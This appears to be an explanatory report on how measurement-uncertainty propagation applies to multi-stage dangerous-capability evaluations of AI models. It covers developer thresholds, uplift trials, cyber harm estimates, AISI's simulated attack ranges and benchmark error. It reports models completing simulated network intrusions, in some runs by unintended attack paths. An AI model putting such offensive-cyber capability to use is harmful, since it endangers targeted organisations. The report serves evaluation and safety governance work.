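# How precise must each stage of a dangerous-capability evaluation be? Linear error propagation applied to multi-stage estimates

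## What measurement uncertainty is and how it passes through a calculation

A dangerous-capability evaluation is a test, or more often a set of tests, of whether an AI model could help someone cause severe harm, for example by making a biological weapon or breaking into a well-defended computer network. Developers use the results to decide whether a model has reached a capability threshold, the level of a dangerous capability at which they have said they will require stronger safeguards. This yes-or-no decision depends on a handful of uncertain estimates, and an evaluator has limited money and time to improve them. Metrology, the science of measurement, has a standard rule for how the uncertainties of several numbers combine into the uncertainty of a result calculated from them. If the rule fits, an evaluator can use it to find which estimate most needs improving, and by how much.

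The yes-or-no answer can determine whether a company deploys a model and what safeguards the model needs. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model that reaches a "High" threshold until it has sufficiently reduced the associated risks, and a model that reaches "Critical" needs safeguards even during development. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August Update*, the company treats two models as High in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, but not in AI self-improvement. These rules may change, since OpenAI was rewriting its framework in August 2026, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026). Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has similar thresholds, including one for models that could significantly help people with basic technical training obtain and use chemical or biological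 weapons. Company frameworks like these also served as a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the European Union, according to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*.

Developers mostly state their thresholds in words. Anthropic comes closest to a number for automated AI research, where one sign that a model has crossed the threshold is a doubling of the earlier rate of AI progress. Anthropic also concedes that it cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will determine whether a model has crossed a threshold. An evaluator who wants to use a threshold in a calculation must therefore first use judgment to choose a number for it.

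OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes a real case. In August 2026, the company's internal tests of Astra, a model it had not yet released, showed large advances in coding and cybersecurity. OpenAI considered those results alongside expert assessments and concluded within days that it could not rule out Critical capability. It then paused internal work with Astra that did not meet tighter security controls. The announcement gives no figure for the uncertainty in either the test results or the expert assessments.

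Evidence of this sort tends to come in stages. A benchmark, which is a fixed set of tasks, yields a score. If the tasks have no single right answer, a person or another language model judges the outputs, so the score also depends on the judge. In an uplift trial, researchers give the model to some people and withhold it from others. The uplift ratio is the performance of people with the model divided by that of people without it. Experts then estimate what nobody has tested, such as how far a trial result carries over to real conditions. This last stage is hard to avoid. Anthropic (2026) wrote in a log of changes to its policy that ruling out its threshold for AI research takes assessments "more subjective than we would like".

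Precision costs money at every stage, whether for tasks, participants or expert hours. The *Guide to the expression of uncertainty in measurement* (2020), guidance on building measurement models from the International Organization of Legal Metrology (OIML), covers the trade-off an evaluator faces between the cost of measuring to a given uncertainty and the cost of the wrong decisions that would follow from measuring less precisely.

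### The GUM and its vocabulary

The rule for combining uncertainties comes from the Guide to the Expression of Uncertainty in Measurement (GUM). Its central document is *Evaluation of measurement data* (2008), from the Joint Committee for Guides in Metrology (JCGM), a body of eight international organisations. In 1977 the International Committee for Weights and Measures, the highest authority in metrology, recognised that laboratories had no agreed way to state uncertainty. A questionnaire went out to 32 national laboratories, and almost all of the 21 that replied wanted a common procedure, but they did not agree on what it should be. Experts from 11 laboratories wrote a short recommendation in 1980, which grew into the full guide. The 2008 text makes only minor corrections to the 1995 version.

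JCGM's *Guide to the expression of uncertainty in measurement* (2023), the introduction to what is now a suite of documents, notes that the main international standards bodies have adopted the GUM's principles in many of their standards. ISO/IEC 17025, the standard for testing and calibration laboratories, requires them to evaluate the uncertainty of their measurements.

The 2008 GUM deals mainly with well-defined physical quantities that have an essentially unique value. By 2023, JCGM takes a broader view, in which the object may be virtual and the process computational. The arithmetic below works for any quantities, physical or not, to which someone can attach a standard deviation. However, JCGM describes measurement as comparison with a standard, and no such standard exists for uplift. AI evaluators can therefore use the same method to combine uncertainties, but they have less assurance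 that two laboratories' numbers mean the same thing.

The GUM's basic term is the measurand, which is the quantity to be measured together with the conditions that define it. How complete the definition must be depends on how much accuracy the user needs. JCGM gives the example of a steel bar about a metre long. Measuring its length to the nearest micrometre requires stating the temperature and pressure at which that length holds, but measuring it to the nearest millimetre does not. "The uplift ratio of this model" is an incomplete definition because it leaves open who the people are, how long they have, and what other tools they may use. An incomplete definition is itself a source of uncertainty, and is the first of the ten sources JCGM lists.

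Error is the gap between a result and the true value. Nobody can know it exactly, because that would require knowing the true value. Uncertainty is the spread of values that one could reasonably assign to the measurand, given what one knows. A result with a large uncertainty may by luck be almost exactly right. More worryingly, an effect that nobody has recognised adds to the error without being counted in the uncertainty. Anthropic found something similar when it reviewed its own work in 2024. Some of its evaluations had left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's ability, such as prompting it to reason step by step before answering. Anthropic judged the risk of a substantial shortfall to be low, but the spread of repeated runs would not have revealed one. Once an evaluator knows of such an effect, the remedy is to correct for it and include the correction's uncertainty in the total.

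The GUM expresses the uncertainty of an estimate as a standard deviation, which it calls the standard uncertainty. Dividing this by the estimate gives the relative standard uncertainty, so a standard uncertainty of 0.3 on an estimate of 1.5 is a relative standard uncertainty of 20%. JCGM wanted a measure that users could carry directly from one result into the next, and that would come out the same however they grouped the components. Both properties matter in what OIML calls a multi-stage model, where the output of one stage is an input to the next.

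This choice rules out padding every figure a little to be safe, a natural habit in safety work. JCGM warns that if an evaluator uses a worst-case bound where the formula requires a standard deviation, the combined figure has no clear meaning and nobody can use it in a later calculation. A safety margin belongs at the end, at the threshold, where everyone can see how large it is.

### Two ways to arrive at a standard uncertainty

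A Type A evaluation uses repeated observations. The evaluator divides the standard deviation $s$ of $n$ independent observations by $\sqrt{n}$ to get the standard uncertainty of their mean. In JCGM's worked example, 20 temperature readings average 100.14 °C with a standard deviation of 1.49 °C, so the standard uncertainty of the average is $1.49/\sqrt{20} = 0.33$ °C. Because of the square root, halving the uncertainty takes four times as many readings.

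A Type B evaluation uses anything else: earlier data, a manufacturer's specification, a handbook, professional judgement. Often the raw material is an interval, and the conversion depends on what the person who gave it meant. JCGM's conversions, for an interval that reaches a distance $a$ either side of its midpoint, are these:

| What the source claims about the interval | Standard uncertainty |
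|---|---|
| Even odds that the value lies inside | $1.48a$ |
| About two chances in three | $a$ |
| 95% confidence | $a/1.96 \approx 0.51a$ |
| Certainly inside, no idea where | $a/\sqrt{3} \approx 0.58a$ |
| Certainly inside, more likely near the middle | $a/\sqrt{6} \approx 0.41a$ |

The first three assume a normal distribution, the fourth a uniform one, and the last a triangular one. If a machinist gives even odds that a part is between 10.07 and 10.15 mm long, the standard uncertainty is $1.48 \times 0.04$, or about 0.06 mm. If the machinist were certain that the length was in that interval, the standard uncertainty would be well under half as much. An evaluator therefore can't use an expert's range without knowing how sure the expert is of it.

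JCGM treats both types as standard deviations of the same nature because it takes probability to be a measure of degree of belief. Some people have been uncomfortable with combining the two types in one sum. On a strict frequency view, probability applies only to events that can repeat many times under the same conditions, which excludes an expert's hunch about a fixed but unknown quantity. The labels "A" and "B" refer only to the method of evaluation and do not correspond to "random" and "systematic".

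Type B evaluations are also needed in practice, because no laboratory has the time and resources to investigate every source of uncertainty statistically. A Type A figure is not always better, either. A standard deviation from ten observations is itself uncertain by about 24%, and one from fifty by about 10%, so a well-informed judgement can be better than a small sample. This seems right within limits, but JCGM adds that a Type B evaluation usually rests on comparatively reliable information, such as a metrologist has when reading a calibration certificate. An expert guessing how a new model would perform in the hands of a determined attacker has much less reliable information, yet both figures enter the formula in exactly the same way.

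### The law of propagation of uncertainty

Suppose an evaluator calculates a result $y$ from $N$ inputs by some function,

$$y = f(x_1, x_2, \ldots, x_N),$$

and has a standard uncertainty $u(x_i)$ for each input. The task is to find $u(y)$.

The derivation begins by replacing the function with a straight-line approximation around the expected values of the inputs, which mathematicians call a first-order Taylor expansion. Write $\mu_i$ for the expected value of input $i$ and $\mu_y$ for the value of the function there. For small deviations,

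$$y - \mu_y \approx \sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i\,(x_i - \mu_i), \qquad c_i = \frac{\partial f}{\partial x_i}.$$

The number $c_i$ is the sensitivity coefficient of input $i$: how much the result changes per unit change in that input, with the other inputs held still. Now square both sides. The right-hand side becomes a sum of squares, $c_i^2(x_i-\mu_i)^2$, plus cross terms that each multiply the deviations of two different inputs. Then take the average over all the values the inputs might have. The average squared deviation of a quantity is its variance, the square of its standard uncertainty. The cross terms average to zero if the inputs are independent (if they share a source of error, the cross terms stay). What remains is

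$$u^2(y) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} c_i^2\,u^2(x_i).$$

This is equation 10 of the GUM, and JCGM calls it the law of propagation of uncertainty. Statisticians call the same approximation the delta method. The works JCGM cites for it include a treatise by Gauss from 1823.

The law requires the function to be close to a straight line over the range of plausible input values. If the function curves noticeably in that range, the evaluator has to add higher-order terms or abandon the approximation. The inputs don't have to be normally distributed, because the derivation uses only their means and variances. But if the evaluator puts 95% confidence intervals through the formula, the result is a 95% interval only if every input is normal.

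An evaluator can also find the sensitivity coefficients without calculus. The evaluator recalculates the result with one input raised by its standard uncertainty, then with that input lowered by the same amount. Half the difference between the two results is that input's contribution, $c_i u(x_i)$. This works just as well when the function is a spreadsheet or a long piece of code.

Because the contributions add as squares, the total uncertainty is smaller than their sum. This reflects the fact that independent deviations sometimes reinforce each other and sometimes cancel. In one of JCGM's examples, a voltage has a Type A uncertainty of 12 µV from repeated readings and a Type B uncertainty of 8.7 µV from the voltmeter's specification. The two combine to 15 µV, whereas adding them directly would give nearly 21 µV.

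### Products and a two-stage example

Many chains of estimates are products: a ratio from one study times a correction from another. For $y = x_1 x_2$ the sensitivity coefficient of $x_1$ is $x_2$, and that of $x_2$ is $x_1$. Put these into the law, divide by $y^2$, and the result is

$$\left[\frac{u(y)}{y}\right]^2 = \left[\frac{u(x_1)}{x_1}\right]^2 + \left[\frac{u(x_2)}{x_2}\right]^2.$$

So in a product the relative variances add. The general form, equation 12 of the GUM, covers any product of powers, $y = c\,x_1^{p_1}x_2^{p_2}\cdots x_N^{p_N}$ with $c$ a constant:

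$$\left[\frac{u(y)}{y}\right]^2 = \sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[p_i\,\frac{u(x_i)}{x_i}\right]^2.$$

Division is the case $p = -1$, and because the exponent is squared, a relative uncertainty in the denominator contributes as much as an equal one in the numerator. An uplift ratio is therefore as sensitive to a poor measurement of the people without the model as to a poor measurement of the people with it. Quantities with larger exponents contribute more. In OIML's example of a simple measurement model, the volume of a cylinder is $\frac{\pi}{4}Ld^2$. If the length $L$ and the diameter $d$ each have a relative uncertainty of 1%, the relative uncertainty of the volume is $\sqrt{1^2 + 2^2}$, or about 2.2%, mostly from the diameter.

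Taking logarithms turns the product $y = x_1x_2$ into the sum $\ln y = \ln x_1 + \ln x_2$, which JCGM notes is exactly linear in the logarithms. Treating the uncertainty of $\ln x$ as the relative uncertainty of $x$ is still an approximation, which is good when relative uncertainties are small.

If an estimate is the product of two independent stages with hypothetical relative standard uncertainties of 10% and 20%, its relative standard uncertainty is √(0.01 + 0.04) = √0.05, or about 22%.

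| | Stage 1 | Stage 2 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| As it stands | 10% | 20% | 22% |
| Halve the smaller uncertainty | 5% | 20% | 21% |
| Halve the larger uncertainty | 10% | 10% | 14% |
| Remove the smaller uncertainty entirely | 0% | 20% | 20% |

Stage 2, the less precise stage, contributes four fifths of the variance, so the result would still have an uncertainty of 20% even if stage 1 were known exactly. If both uncertainties come from repeated observations, halving either one takes four times as many observations at that stage. Halving the uncertainty at stage 1 reduces the uncertainty of the result from 22% to 21%, while halving it at stage 2 reduces it to 14%.

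The GUM does not cover how to use a result and its uncertainty to decide whether "a certain course of action may be safely undertaken". The rule would still appeal to an evaluator with a limited budget. It seems to let them start from the uncertainty the decision can tolerate, which metrologists call the target uncertainty, and work backwards to the precision each stage needs, without spending money on precision that makes no difference. The rest of this report examines whether that works for a dangerous-capability evaluation, where some stages may have uncertainties far above 20% and may share their errors.

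## Writing the evaluation chain as an equation

The law of propagation of uncertainty starts from a formula. Any textbook has one for the volume of a cylinder, but an evaluator of dangerous capabilities has only a threshold stated in a company policy and several sets of test results, with no agreed formula to connect them. To write one, the evaluator decides what quantity the threshold refers to, chooses how the inputs combine, and then checks the formula against tests of the whole chain where any exist. The law takes the formula as given, so a wrong formula can produce a small uncertainty around a wrong answer.

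### What quantity is the threshold about?

The biological thresholds are the easiest to compare, because the three main developers all have one. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) collects the wording in force in spring 2026. Anthropic has since issued version 3.4 of its policy, in July 2026. OpenAI's wording dates from April 2025, and the commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* quotes the company's definition of a "novice". Google DeepMind's wording comes from version 3.0 of its framework, dated September 2025. The company moved to version 3.1 in April 2026. According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, that version adds an earlier tier of "tracked" levels, which prompt an assessment before a model reaches a critical level.

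| Threshold | Who gets the help | Compared with what | How much help is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known weapons | People with basic technical backgrounds | Not stated | "Significantly help" |
| Anthropic, novel weapons | A team with millions of dollars and recent PhDs | The best AI models of 2023 | Enough to replace one of perhaps hundreds of world-leading specialists |
| OpenAI, High | Anyone with a basic relevant technical background | Tools available in 2021 | "Meaningful" assistance |
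| Google DeepMind, level 1 | "Low to medium resourced actors" | Reference scenarios | Additional expected harm "at severe scale" |

The last column causes the most trouble. The developers don't specify whether raising a novice's chance of success from 10% to 13% is significant help, or whether raising it from 10% to 30% is. Two evaluators could therefore agree on every number in a trial and still disagree about whether the model had crossed the threshold. In the GUM's terms, the developers have only partly defined the measurand.

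Anthropic ran into this problem with its own threshold for novel weapons, which also used the phrase "significantly help". In the April 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.7, the company conceded that, on a literal reading, "many models already" gave such help, as Anterola and colleagues report. It still judged Opus 4.7 to be below the threshold because the literal reading did not match the risk it had in mind. Anthropic then rewrote the threshold in version 3.3 of the policy and described the change as a clarification, according to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*. The threshold now depends on whether a model can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. This is the most complete definition in the table, although it does not specify how likely the team must be to succeed. The threshold for known weapons still uses "significantly help", even though Anthropic conceded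 in the same system card that it was hard to be confident whether a model passed it.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind define their cybersecurity thresholds in terms of different quantities. OpenAI's High threshold is about what a model can do, such as automating whole operations against "reasonably hardened targets", so an evaluator needs a success rate against some class of target. Google DeepMind's is about consequences, namely "sufficient uplift" to cause additional expected harm at severe scale, so an evaluator needs an estimate of harm with and without AI. A model could therefore be above OpenAI's threshold and below Google DeepMind's. Anthropic dropped its undecided cyber category in version 3.0 of its policy.

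Other industries are more exact. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, cite the US aviation regulator, which requires that failures preventing safe flight happen less than once in a billion flight hours. They also argue that predictions containing words like "significantly" are hard to falsify, so people learn little from them.

A numerical threshold can still leave much unspecified. For automated AI research, OpenAI's counterpart to Anthropic's doubling is roughly a fivefold speed-up that lasts "several months". Anterola and colleagues show that the two thresholds can agree. A year at double speed gives one extra year of ordinary progress, and so do three months at five times the ordinary speed, since (5 − 1) × 3 = 12 months. This equivalence holds only if the companies start from the same baseline rate and "several" means three.

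They then apply a fivefold threshold to Claude Mythos Preview, a model Anthropic announced in April 2026. Using a composite benchmark index, they divide the recent rate of improvement, 43.6 points a year, by an earlier rate of 16.4, which gives a ratio of 2.66. Starting from Anthropic's immediately preceding model instead gives 3.29. Both ratios are between two and five. A ratio above two doesn't put Mythos over Anthropic's own threshold, which requires a full year's worth of doubled progress, plausibly due to automation. But changing the reference model alone raised the ratio by almost a quarter, before accounting for any uncertainty in the scores.

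A usable measurand for an uplift threshold could be the ratio of two success rates on a stated task within a stated time. The numerator is the success rate of people with a stated background using a stated model, with its safeguards either on or off. The denominator is the success rate of similar people using stated other tools. Reasonable people will still pick different numbers for "significant", but they will know that they disagree about how large this ratio must be.

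### How the inputs combine

Suppose a task has $K$ stages and all of them must succeed. The probability of completing the task is

$$P = p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_K,$$

where $p_k$ is the probability that stage $k$ succeeds *given that every earlier stage has succeeded*. This product is exact. It follows from the definition of conditional probability, and it doesn't require the stages to be independent.

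Stage tests often don't measure the success rate among those who completed the earlier stages. To test stage 3, an evaluator will usually set up a clean starting point, as if stages 1 and 2 had gone well, and let every participant or model attempt it from there. The resulting rate includes those who would never have reached stage 3. Suppose half of all attackers are skilled and succeed at any stage 90% of the time, while the other half succeed 10% of the time. Tested separately, each of two stages has a success rate of 50%, so the product is 25%. But the share who complete both is (0.81 + 0.01)/2, or 41%, because those who pass the first stage are mostly skilled and succeed at the second 82% of the time. With three stages, the product is 12.5% and the true figure is 36.5%, so the gap grows with the length of the chain.

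The error can also go the other way. An attacker who reaches stage 3 in a real attempt may have done stage 2 badly, or an AI agent may have used up most of its token budget (the amount of text it may process in a run). In both cases, testing stage 3 from a clean start overstates the success rate. So an evaluator can't assume that a product of separately tested rates errs on the safe side.

Some stages have alternative routes, and any one of them will do. If the routes fail independently, the probability that at least one works is

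$$p = 1 - (1 - p_a)(1 - p_b)\cdots$$

If two routes have success rates of 90% and 30% and fail independently, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.1 × 0.7 = 93%. The sensitivity coefficient of each route is the failure probability of the other, so it is 0.7 for the good route and 0.1 for the poor one. Measuring the poor route more precisely therefore does little to improve the combined estimate, whereas in a chain where every stage must succeed, the weakest stage has the largest sensitivity coefficient. The independence assumption can change the result substantially. Two routes that each work half the time give a combined rate of 75% if they fail independently, but 50% if the same skill decides both.

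Leaving a route out makes the estimate too low. Anterola and colleagues divide a biological attack into six stages and treat two of them as having alternative routes. They warn that using a single small probability for either of these stages would understate the chance of success. They put no numbers into this model because they think no published stage-by-stage estimates could support a threshold.

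The same uplift ratio, $U = p_{\text{with}}/p_{\text{without}}$, can describe very different changes. An increase from 1% to 3% and one from 20% to 60% both give a ratio of 3, although the second adds twenty times as many successes per attempt. The ratio is also limited because no success rate can exceed 100%. If half the people succeed without the model, the ratio cannot exceed 2, so no model could reach a threshold of 3. For that threshold, an evaluator should choose a trial task hard enough that fewer than a third of people succeed unaided.

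To get from success rates to consequences, Murray and colleagues multiply how often someone tries by the probability that the attempt succeeds and the harm when it does. An evaluator can do this separately for each kind of attack and add up the results. The relative variances add within each product, as before, but the absolute variances add when independent products are summed, so one very large product can dominate the uncertainty of the total.

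### An estimate of expected harm from cyberattacks

Anterola and colleagues applied this structure to cyberattacks in July 2026. For each type of attack $j$, their expected harm is

$$E[H_j] = N_j \times P_j \times h_j,$$

with $N_j$ the number of attempts a year, $P_j$ the probability of success and $h_j$ the harm per success. The effect of AI is the harm with AI minus the harm without it, summed over all types of attack.

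Anterola and colleagues start from a baseline of USD 500 billion a year in global cybercrime damage without AI, with a 90% confidence interval from USD 100 billion to USD 1 trillion. The figure comes from Lukosiute and colleagues, who drew on 27 earlier estimates, two victim surveys and data on security spending. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to only USD 16.6 billion. Anterola and colleagues divided the USD 500 billion among ten types of attack, from mass phishing to disruption of critical infrastructure, and chose the parameters so that the ten would add up to the total. As they acknowledge, the ten estimates are therefore not independent evidence.

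They then estimated the extra harm if the public had access to a model as capable as Mythos Preview. For phishing, they assumed 20% more attempts than the baseline of 80 million, a 12% success rate for the extra attempts, and a loss of USD 10,000 per success, which comes to USD 19.2 billion. The ten types total USD 67.9 billion a year, about 73% of which comes from the two least sophisticated classes of attacker. To allow for other ways of releasing a model, they multiplied each type's harm by an exposure factor relative to public access.

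| Release condition | Extra harm if baseline is USD 100 billion | If USD 500 billion | If USD 1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anyone can download the model | 27.2 | 135.8 | 271.6 |
| Public access | 13.6 | 67.9 | 135.8 |
| Public access with safety filters | 7.9 | 39.3 | 78.7 |
| Trusted users only | 0.06 | 0.32 | 0.63 |
| Internal use only | under 0.01 | under 0.01 | under 0.01 |

*Billions of US dollars a year, from Anterola and colleagues.*

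Anterola and colleagues compare these figures with a reference of USD 1 billion, taken from California's law on frontier AI. The figure for public access is far above the reference, and the figure for trusted access is below it. However, the law's figure and theirs have different measurands, even though both are in dollars. The law's figure is for property damage from a single incident, whereas theirs is an annual total made up mostly of small crimes. The baseline also includes what companies spend on defence, which isn't property damage, and leaves out stolen intellectual property. They acknowledge all of this and call the reference an order-of-magnitude comparison.

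The formula's USD 67.9 billion includes only the additional attempts. In the formula, attackers who would have struck anyway keep their old success rates, as if none of them used the new model.

Suppose instead that low- and mid-level attackers did use it, and that their success rates rose to those Anterola and colleagues give for the extra attempts. Phishing attempts that would have happened anyway, for instance, would succeed 12% of the time instead of 10%. By the same arithmetic, this would add about USD 96.5 billion and bring the total to USD 164 billion. This structural decision would more than double the result, even though no list of input uncertainties includes it.

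Other structural choices may make the estimate too high. The calculation ignores defenders' use of AI. If their AI use cancelled 75% of the extra harm from the two least sophisticated classes of attacker, the total would fall to about USD 30.7 billion. The ten types of attack also overlap. For example, stolen passwords can be the first step of a ransomware attack, so adding up the harm from each type may count some of it twice.

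Anterola and colleagues did not propagate uncertainty through the model. The method they follow, from Murray and colleagues, requires a range for every input and a Monte Carlo simulation, a step they say they have deferred. The table varies only the baseline. Their conclusion about public access probably holds, because the central estimate is 68 times the reference. Their conclusion about trusted access is much weaker, because it depends on exposure factors they describe as their own uncited assumptions. If those factors were a little more than three times too low, the estimate would exceed USD 1 billion.

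### Checking the chain against complete runs

An evaluator can compare the formula with the end-to-end success rate if someone has tested the whole chain in a single run. The best public data come from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models. AISI built "The Last Ones", a simulated 32-step attack on a company network that it estimates would take a human expert 20 hours. The agent starts with access to the network and can use up to 100 million tokens per run. According to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, finishing in 3 of 10 runs and averaging 22 steps. Claude Opus 4.6 came next, averaging 16.

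Folkerts and colleagues, cited by Anterola and colleagues, found that raising the token budget on this range from 10 million to 100 million improved performance by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. AISI also expects that Mythos Preview would do better with more than 100 million tokens. A success rate on this range means little without the token budget, so the budget should be part of the definition of the measurand, as the temperature is for the steel bar.

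The average number of steps does not determine the completion rate, so it cannot substitute for it, even though every run yields a step count and few runs finish. Ten runs average 22 steps if they all stop at step 22, and also if six finish and four stop at step 7, but the completion rate is 0% in the first case and 60% in the second.

Anterola and colleagues' table seems to contain a real case of this, but only because it mixes results from two versions of Mythos Preview. It shows GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview both averaging 22 steps but finishing 2 and 6 runs out of 10. The Mythos version that averaged 22 steps finished 3 runs, and a newer version finished 6, as AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* shows. AISI also reports that GPT-5.5 finished 3 runs, where OpenAI reported 2. GPT-5.5 and the earlier Mythos version therefore look much alike.

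The comparison with Opus 4.6 gives a better hint. If all 32 steps were equally hard and a run ended at the first failure, Opus 4.6's average of 16 steps would imply that about 22% of its runs finish, and the first Mythos version's average of 22 steps would imply about 46%. Opus 4.6 finished none of its ten runs and the first Mythos version finished three. Ten runs are too few to rule out either rate, but both counts are lower than these rates predict, as one would expect if a few hard steps late in the chain stop most runs.

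The gap is much larger when a stage product is compared directly with complete runs. In an appendix, Anterola and colleagues multiply stage probabilities for a ransomware attack, taken from a SaferAI study of cyber risk, and get 0.084. The completion rate they take from AISI's simulated network is 0.60, about seven times higher. They call this an open question and use the 0.60 in their harm estimate. Part of the gap arises because the product includes a 60% chance of getting into the network, whereas AISI's agents start inside. Removing that stage raises the product to 0.14, which still leaves a factor of about four. AISI's network also has no active defenders, and an agent isn't penalized for setting off alarms. This makes it an easier target than a real company, so the 0.60 can't simply be taken as the right figure for one.

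Complete runs give unreliable estimates when success is rare. A model that finishes one run in ten will finish none of ten runs about 35% of the time. In 2024, researchers at Google DeepMind proposed the milestone method to address this. They split a task into milestones, and when an agent fails at one, they place it at the start of the next and let it continue. Multiplying the milestones' success rates gives an estimate for the whole task even if no run ever finishes unaided. Højmark and colleagues (2024) tested the method in *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* and found that it reduced the variance of the estimate but underestimated the true success rate on many realistic tasks. Underestimating is the worse error for a safety decision, and the smaller variance would make the estimate look more trustworthy than it is.

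Anterola and colleagues base their proposed cyber threshold on complete runs instead of the dollar estimate. A model would need stronger safeguards once its completion rate on The Last Ones, with 100 million tokens, is distinguishable from zero. To guard against a lucky run, they require the lower end of the Clopper–Pearson confidence interval to be above zero. This adds no protection, because a single success is enough to meet the requirement. Requiring stronger safeguards after one completion may be a sensible precaution, but evaluators should know that this is the rule they are adopting.

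The range is already too easy for newer models. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes a harder range with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted way in. With their cyber safeguards disabled, both Astra models solved it in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. The Astra models found attack paths that AISI had not intended. If an evaluator had listed the stages in advance, the list would have been wrong, and the formula would have left out routes the models used.

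### An invented example

Most evaluators will not have complete runs for the quantity they care about, least of all for biological threats, and will have to build an estimate from pieces. The following example is invented, including every number in it. A developer has a new model and wants to know its uplift ratio, $Y$, for people with basic technical training on a fixed task under real conditions. The developer has decided that a ratio of 3 counts as "significant help". It has not run a trial of the new model, so it calculates

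$$Y = U \times S \times t.$$

| Input (all invented) | Meaning | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| $U$ | Uplift ratio from a trial of an earlier model | 1.8 |
| $S$ | New model's benchmark score divided by the earlier model's | 1.38 |
| $t$ | Factor that carries trial results over to real conditions | 0.8 |

The estimated ratio is 1.8 × 1.38 × 0.8 = 1.99, about a third below the threshold of 3. The true ratio would have to be 51% higher than this estimate to reach the threshold. Because the formula is a product, a 10% error in any one input shifts the result by 10%.

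The product also contains an assumption that the developer should not overlook: uplift rises in proportion to the benchmark score. This can't be right in general. If the earlier model had given no help at all, so that $U = 1$, a new model with twice the score would come out with an uplift ratio of 2 before the correction for real conditions, although the trial had found nothing to double. One alternative is to scale only the part of the ratio above 1:

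$$Y = 1 + (U - 1) \times S \times t.$$

With the invented numbers, this gives 1.88 instead of 1.99, a small difference. But if the new model scored three times as high as the model in the trial, the product would give 4.32 and the alternative 2.92, which are on opposite sides of the threshold. The simple product is therefore acceptable only when the two models' scores are fairly close.

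## The uncertainty of benchmark scores and judge ratings

In the invented example, the developer multiplies the uplift ratio by $S = 1.38$, the new model's benchmark score divided by the earlier model's. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that experts graded the earlier model on 2,000 tasks and found that it got 30% right. The developer then gave the new model 200 tasks from the same pool and had a language model grade the answers. After correcting for the judge's mistakes, the developer gets a score of 41.3%, which is 1.38 times the earlier model's. The developer now needs a standard uncertainty for the 41.3% that accounts for the choice of tasks, randomness in the model's answers, the prompt, and the judge.

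### Sampling error

If a model gets a share $p$ of $n$ independent questions right, the standard uncertainty of its score is

$$u(p) = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

The binomial formula gives a Type A evaluation of uncertainty for observations that can only be right or wrong. A score of 46% on 200 questions has a standard uncertainty of √(0.46 × 0.54/200) = 0.035, or 3.5 percentage points.

The uncertainty of a product of estimates depends on the relative uncertainty of each estimate, which grows as a benchmark score falls. On 200 questions, it is 7.7% for a score of 46% but 31% for a score of 5%. A benchmark on which models rarely succeed therefore needs many more questions to be an equally precise input. Reaching a relative uncertainty of 10% takes 100 questions if the model gets half of them right and 1,900 if it gets one in twenty right.

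The formula breaks down on small tests. Claude Opus 4.6 finished none of its ten runs on AISI's simulated network, so $p = 0$ and the formula gives an uncertainty of zero, even though ten failures don't prove that the model could never succeed. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) raises a broader objection. Evaluators usually build a confidence interval from the standard error (statisticians' term for the standard uncertainty of an estimate) by assuming that the estimate is normally distributed. The paper finds that this works with thousands of questions but usually understates the uncertainty greatly with fewer than a few hundred.

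A Bayesian calculation gives a nonzero estimate and a nonzero uncertainty even when every run fails. If every success rate from 0% to 100% was equally plausible beforehand, ten failures in ten runs give an expected success rate of 8.3%, with a standard uncertainty of 7.7 percentage points. *Don’t Pass@𝑘*, a paper on scoring repeated runs, recommends Bayesian estimates for comparing models from few samples. With only ten runs, the starting assumption strongly affects the result, so the evaluator should state that assumption.

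The binomial formula also assumes that the questions are independent. Benchmarks often contain groups of related questions, such as several about one passage, and a model that misreads the passage may get them all wrong. If the questions come in groups of $k$ and results within a group have correlation $\rho$, the variance is $1 + (k-1)\rho$ times the binomial value. For 200 questions in 40 groups of five, with a correlation of 0.5, the variance triples and the standard uncertainty rises from 0.035 to 0.061.

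Miller's *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (2024) shows how to calculate standard errors for language-model tests that contain groups of related questions. These standard errors can be more than three times as large as ordinary ones, according to *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for comparing evaluations. Repeated runs of one question also form a group, so running 200 questions five times each gives 1,000 results in 200 groups.

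### Repeated runs

A score would change if the evaluator had picked other questions, and it can also change when the same model answers the same questions again. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) calls the first effect data noise and the second prediction noise. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance for outside evaluators from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, warns that turning off random sampling does not entirely remove prediction noise, because answers can depend on how a provider batches requests. The network's members are nine countries and the European Union.

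Write $\sigma_b^2$ for the variance between questions and $\sigma_w^2$ for the variance between repeated answers to one question. With $R$ runs of each of $n$ questions,

$$u^2 = \frac{1}{n}\left(\sigma_b^2 + \frac{\sigma_w^2}{R}\right).$$

For a score of 50%, the variance between questions and the variance between runs on the same question add up to 0.25. Suppose the variance between questions is 0.15. With 200 questions, the standard uncertainty is 0.035 for a single run and 0.029 for five runs, and further runs cannot reduce it below 0.027. Adding questions reduces the uncertainty from both sources.

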